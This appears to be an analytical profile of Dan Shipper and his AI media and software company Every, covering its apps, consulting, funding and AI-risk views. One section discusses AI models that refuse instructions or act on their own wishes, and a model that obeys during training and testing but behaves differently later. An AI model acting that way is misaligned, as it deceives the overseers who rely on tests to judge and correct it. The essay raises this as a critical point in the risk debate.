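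Patel and Shipper disagree less about the present. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that the models' inability to learn in basic ways does limit their usefulness at work. But Shipper claims that no tipping point is coming. He expects artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an agent so useful that it makes economic sense never to turn it off, but he thinks even this agent will need a person to decide what it should pursue. He may be right, but that might not protect many jobs. If AI could also judge the quality of the work, the person setting the goal wouldn't have to be an expert, and a company might need only a few such people.

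### What he says about AI risk

In the same Fortune interview, Shipper complained that too many companies were either trying to build "the machine god" or worrying about Armageddon, and said he was doing neither. He was explaining why Every helps people use AI in their jobs and lives, not dismissing AI risk. He thought too few companies were trying to provide that help.

Shipper addressed the risk of losing control of AI in his May 2026 conversation with Gell, who said it would be frightening if models could refuse instructions and act on their own wishes. Shipper acknowledged that people on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, have written a "gigantic literature" arguing that nobody can prove this will never happen. He answered that models had become more compliant as they developed, and that companies had every incentive to keep making them so, because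 customers don't want an agent that would rather play than work. In "After Automation" he wrote that models already show sparks of play, boredom and rebellion, which developers suppress. He added that his conclusions would change if models began to pursue ends of their own. He expects general AI to arrive and thinks it will be good.

He argues that the trend and the incentives point away from catastrophe, but he doesn't claim it is impossible. The trend is weaker evidence than he suggests. One of the main worries on LessWrong is that a system will obey during training and testing but behave differently later, and such a system would also appear increasingly compliant.

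Compliance doesn't prevent misuse either, since an obedient model can help someone with harmful aims. Shipper says little about that danger in the essay or the interviews. "After Automation" does mention Calif, a small security firm that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find a way to attack Apple's macOS in five days, which usually takes weeks or months. He presents this as an example of the ambitious work experts can now do.

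## Running Every as a media and software company

Shipper ran Every with Baschez until August 2023, when Baschez left to lead Lex, a word processor he had created. After three years of working in Google Docs, Baschez thought writers had far worse tools than programmers and designers did. He wanted to build a better word processor and find out what GPT-3 could do in it, so he made a prototype in his spare time and sent it to friends who wrote. Most responded politely, but a few loved it. When Every launched Lex in October 2022, about 25,000 people joined the waiting list overnight.

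The founders then had to decide whether to keep Lex inside Every. They had planned to run software products there, but came to think Lex could grow much bigger with venture capital and that a media company was the wrong place for that kind of business. In Every's *Announcing Lex’s $2.75m Seed Round, Led by True Ventures*, Baschez called this the hardest decision they had ever made. He dated the start of his work on Lex to nine months before the announcement, which would put it after the launch, so Shipper's date of August 2022 fits better.

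Every (2023) published Shipper's account of the split on 23 August. Baschez became chief executive of Lex, and Shipper remained chief executive of Every. Lex (2023) told its users the same day that it had raised $2.75 million in a round led by the venture firm True Ventures. Every's paying subscribers got Lex's paid plans for free. Baschez wrote that Every's investors were happy with the deal, but neither founder said what share of Lex, if any, Every kept.

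Shipper described what followed in an essay that Every (2024) published in July. Every had lost one of its top writers, and the social network X had changed its algorithm and was sending fewer readers to articles. Monthly revenue began to fall. The company roughly broke even, so Shipper worried that lower revenue would mean less money for writing, which would reduce revenue further. He signed the lead writer, Evan Armstrong, to a new contract. He also started his podcast, partly because X had begun to promote video. In about eight months the show drew 740,000 views on X, more than three times its total on YouTube.

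The return to software began in spring 2024, when Brandon Gell, an old friend, emailed Shipper. Gell had just sold Clyde, an insurance-technology startup, and wanted to start a studio for new products. Shipper brought him in to start it at Every. Finding new readers had become harder, so Shipper wanted to earn more from existing subscribers.

### How the writing and the software fit together

Shipper explained the business most fully in September 2025 (Every, 2025). Staff use AI first for every task and write about what they notice. When they need a tool that doesn't exist, someone builds it. If colleagues start using it, Every releases it to readers. The company then teaches other businesses what has worked.

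Four apps came out of this process. Cora is an email assistant, Sparkle organises the files on a Mac, Spiral helps people write, and Monologue turns speech into text. Spiral grew out of an article Shipper wrote. An experiment that never becomes a product can still become an article that subscribers pay to read, so Shipper calls research and development a profit centre for Every. Some experiments become separate companies, as Lex did. Another is Good Start Labs, which teaches AI models to play games and raised $3.6 million in October 2025.

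The apps also bring in readers. In *Writing is building, but software is now content*, Haldar quoted Shipper as saying that 10,000 people had joined Cora's waiting list, that all of them were now Every subscribers, and that no article could have done that. Most must have subscribed to the free newsletter, because Every still had fewer than 10,000 paying subscribers in November 2026.

One subscription covers the writing and the software. Every added Cora to its $20-a-month bundle in February 2025 and in June offered it to the public for $15 a month, so someone who wanted only Cora could get everything else for another $5. The founders had priced their newsletters on the same reasoning in 2020. But an extra reader of an essay costs Every almost nothing, while an AI app costs money each time someone uses it, so a subscriber who uses all the apps heavily could cost more than they pay.

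By November 2026 Every charged $30 a month or $288 a year for its standard plan. In August it was also selling an All Access plan for $625 a year, which included credits to spend with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. The credits give Every another commercial tie to labs whose models it reviews. Some of Every's tools don't come with a subscription. In *Understanding Every's Ecosystem*, Jalaiyah Bolden told customers that some are open to everyone and that Every is releasing others gradually.

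### Consulting and training

Every's consultants study how a company works, look for places where AI could help, and train the staff to use it. Shipper expected consulting to bring in $1 million to $2 million in 2025. Subscriptions then brought in about $1.2 million a year, so consulting probably earned at least as much. He wrote that consulting paid for the writing and the products, showed him where AI failed in large companies, and might become a way to sell those companies subscriptions.

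Bentes (2026) reported in *Every.to*, a summary of the company's own posts, that Every held 145 training sessions for 1,530 people at client companies in 2025. Another 5,395 people took part in its eight "camps", which taught the latest AI tools. In February 2026 Every narrowed its consulting to finance and technology firms. By then it had worked with more than 100 companies, about two dozen of them closely. Every reported that one hedge fund had cut an investment analysis from a week to minutes and that a recruiting firm was saving each recruiter five to ten hours a week. These figures come from the company selling the services, and they don't show whether the faster work was as good.

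### One person, one product

Shipper told Platformer that at one stage 12 to 15 people were running six software products and a daily newsletter. They could do it because AI writes essentially all of Every's code. A single engineer can build, release and run a product for real customers, and Every can add people if the product does well. Shipper compared this with *The New York Times*, which built its bundle of games, cooking and sports coverage only after 150 years as a newspaper.

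Naveen Naidu produced nearly all of Monologue's code himself using Codex and Anthropic's Opus, according to *Chain of Thought Insights*, Bentes's summary of Shipper's columns. Naidu also used AI for customer service, market research and product decisions.

The "one person" behind each product has some help, though. Cora's manager, Kieran Klaassen, had a part-time senior engineer, and the products shared a design team. In September 2026 Every's *Our Team* named one general manager each for Cora, Spiral and Monologue, as well as several other engineers, a head of platform and a customer-support specialist. So one person makes the decisions and does most of the building, while the company provides much of what a solo founder would lack, including a large audience for the launch.

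### Copying an editor's judgment

Every uses AI in its own work, including an agent for copy-editing. Shipper thinks Kate Lee, the editor-in-chief, has the best eye for copy in the company. As Every grew, she was correcting launch emails and web pages as well as articles, on top of many other duties. Shipper had been trying to automate her copy-editing since GPT-3, but for years it didn't work.

Lee had already written down some of her standards. In March 2026 Eleanor Warnock, who edits for Every, wrote that Lee had put the company's style guide into a shared Claude project for everyone to use. An editor's past edits also show preferences she applies but hasn't thought to put in a style guide.

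Shipper collected 30,000 of Lee's edits and used them to write a prompt, or instructions for an existing model. He then back-tested the prompt by running it on drafts Lee had already edited, checking where its changes differed from hers, and revising it to bring the two closer.

Staff can now tag the Every Agent, the company's AI agent in the messaging app Slack, and ask for a "Kate copy edit". The agent opens the Google Doc and enters its corrections as suggested changes. Lee may then edit the draft further, and the agent learns from what it missed.

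Shipper said this had become possible because the models were now good enough at following instructions to apply a complicated prompt, and good enough at using a browser to work inside a document. He also said the agent isn't perfect and that AI still can't fully automate copy-editing.

He gave no error rate. He built the prompt from Lee's old edits and then tested it on the old documents, so a good score could overstate the agent's accuracy by including cases the prompt already covered. Lee's corrections to new drafts are a better test. The agent also improves through those corrections, so she has to keep checking at least some of its work.

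### Growth since 2024

Every is a private company. The figures below come from its own posts or from journalists who presumably got them from the company.

| Date | People | Recurring revenue | Paying subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 7 full-time | $60,000 a month ($720,000 a year) | Almost 4,000 | Every |
| Mid-2025 | 14, full-time and contract | $1 million a year | Not given | Mercury |
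| September 2025 | 15 full-time | About $1.2 million a year | Not given | Every |
| Spring 2026 | About 30 | Not given | Not given | Platformer |
| November 2026 | 35 | Not given | Almost 10,000 | Garfinkle |

Every had almost 2,400 paying subscribers in January 2021. It took more than three and a half years to add the next 1,600, then only about two years to add another 6,000. The faster growth followed the move into software, but public interest in AI was also rising, so the apps may not explain all of it. Garfinkle also reported about 130,000 free subscribers in November 2026, so roughly one in 14 subscribers pays.

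The 2025 revenue figures aren't quite consistent. Shipper wrote in September that recurring revenue had grown by an average of 15% a month for three months. At that rate, it would have had to start at about $790,000 to reach $1.2 million, but Mercury gave a figure of $1 million for June. Growing from $1 million to $1.2 million in three months would take only about 6% a month. Rounding may explain part of the gap, or Shipper may have counted different months.

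Every's staff numbers depend on whom it counts. Bentes's summary listed nine full-time employees at the end of 2024, plus 20 to 30 contractors. Shipper cites growth from about 15 people to 30 to argue that automation creates work for experts. Some of that growth could be contractors' work moving to employees.

### Two rounds of investment

Shipper (2025) announced a $2 million round on 21 May in *So, We Raised Some Money*. Reid Hoffman and the venture firm StartingLine led it. Will England of the investment firm Walleye Capital, one of Every's consulting clients, also took part. Shipper called it a "sip seed round" because Every could draw on the money when needed instead of taking it all at once. He said AI let the company do more with less and it didn't need "a giant pile of cash".

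Four months later he wrote that Every had raised less than $2 million in total. The full $2 million of new money plus the $600,000 or more from the Bedrock round would have exceeded that. He was probably counting only the new money Every had drawn so far, which would have been less than $1.4 million.

In November 2026 Every raised $17.5 million, almost nine times as much, in a round led by Jesse Beyroutey of the venture firm IA Ventures. The round valued the company at $110 million, including the new money. Other investors included Betaworks and Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. At Firefly, Shipper had taken only $20,000 from outside investors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI media company Every raises $17.5M to help teams become AI-native* that the money would go into a single subscription combining writing, software and training for teams.

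If all the money bought new shares, the investors in this round together own about 16% of Every ($17.5 million of its $110 million valuation). The shares of existing owners, including Shipper and earlier investors, were worth the other $92.5 million. Shipper's personal stake isn't public.

The $110 million valuation also depends heavily on future growth. Ten thousand subscribers paying $288 each would bring in about $2.9 million a year, and the valuation is roughly 38 times that. The estimate is rough because some subscribers pay other prices and consulting adds revenue. Shipper also went straight to Beyroutey, a close friend since college, without seeking competing offers. Beyroutey's firm and the investors who joined it agreed to the valuation, but others might have valued Every differently.

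Shipper told Garfinkle that the deal lets him make all the decisions, but he didn't explain which legal terms guarantee this. A founder can own less than half of a company and still control it through shares with extra votes or the right to appoint most of the board.

He also changed his title to "Philosopher King", after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. He called the change symbolic and said it would have been "completely off the table" in a normal venture deal. His job probably hasn't changed, since nobody else appears to have become chief executive. Every's staff list from September, before the change, listed Shipper as chief executive and Gell as chief operating officer. Stanciuc still called Shipper chief executive on the day Every announced the round.

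### Venture money and the AI labs

When Garfinkle suggested that venture funding usually doesn't work out for media companies, Shipper laughed and said, "It works out never, actually." Garfinkle's examples of failure included Vice, The Messenger and Quibi. Shipper replied that Every is part technology company and that he took the money from someone who understands what he wants to build and lets him build it.

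Shipper's control protects Every from investors who might push it to grow in ways he dislikes, but the company still needs to grow. For the new investors to triple their money, Every would have to be worth at least $330 million. Income from software and consulting makes that more plausible than it would be with a newsletter alone, but consulting usually needs more staff as it grows.

The other danger is that an AI lab could make one of Every's apps unnecessary by adding a feature to its own products. When Casey Newton of Platformer asked about this, Shipper began by saying, "I don't have an answer to it." The labs support Every and also partly compete with it.

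Shipper still had some hope, because he thought better models wouldn't remove the need for Every's independent reviews. He also compared the labs to oven makers, who don't necessarily know how to make a soufflé, though he admitted that the labs sometimes decide to make one too. In the 2025 plan he had argued that anyone could copy one of Every's apps, but not the whole collection along with Every's writing, audience and brand. He planned to make the apps more useful together by letting them share information. For example, Sparkle could pass words from a subscriber's file names to Monologue, which would then recognise them in speech.

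These arguments are stronger for Every's reviews and teaching than for its apps. A reader can trust Every to say which model is best and still use the email assistant made by that model's lab. Sharing information between its apps might help Every compete, but a lab whose assistant already handles someone's email, files and writing could do the same.

Shipper relies mostly on speed for the software. He told Newton that his staff have to care about making something excellent and still be willing to throw it out every three to six months. The company rebuilt Spiral for its third version in October 2025 and relaunched Sparkle in April 2026. By November 2026, its standard plan advertised the Every Agent, Monologue, Compound Engineering (a set of skills for coding agents) and "more". Monologue was the only app named there of the four Shipper had presented 14 months earlier.
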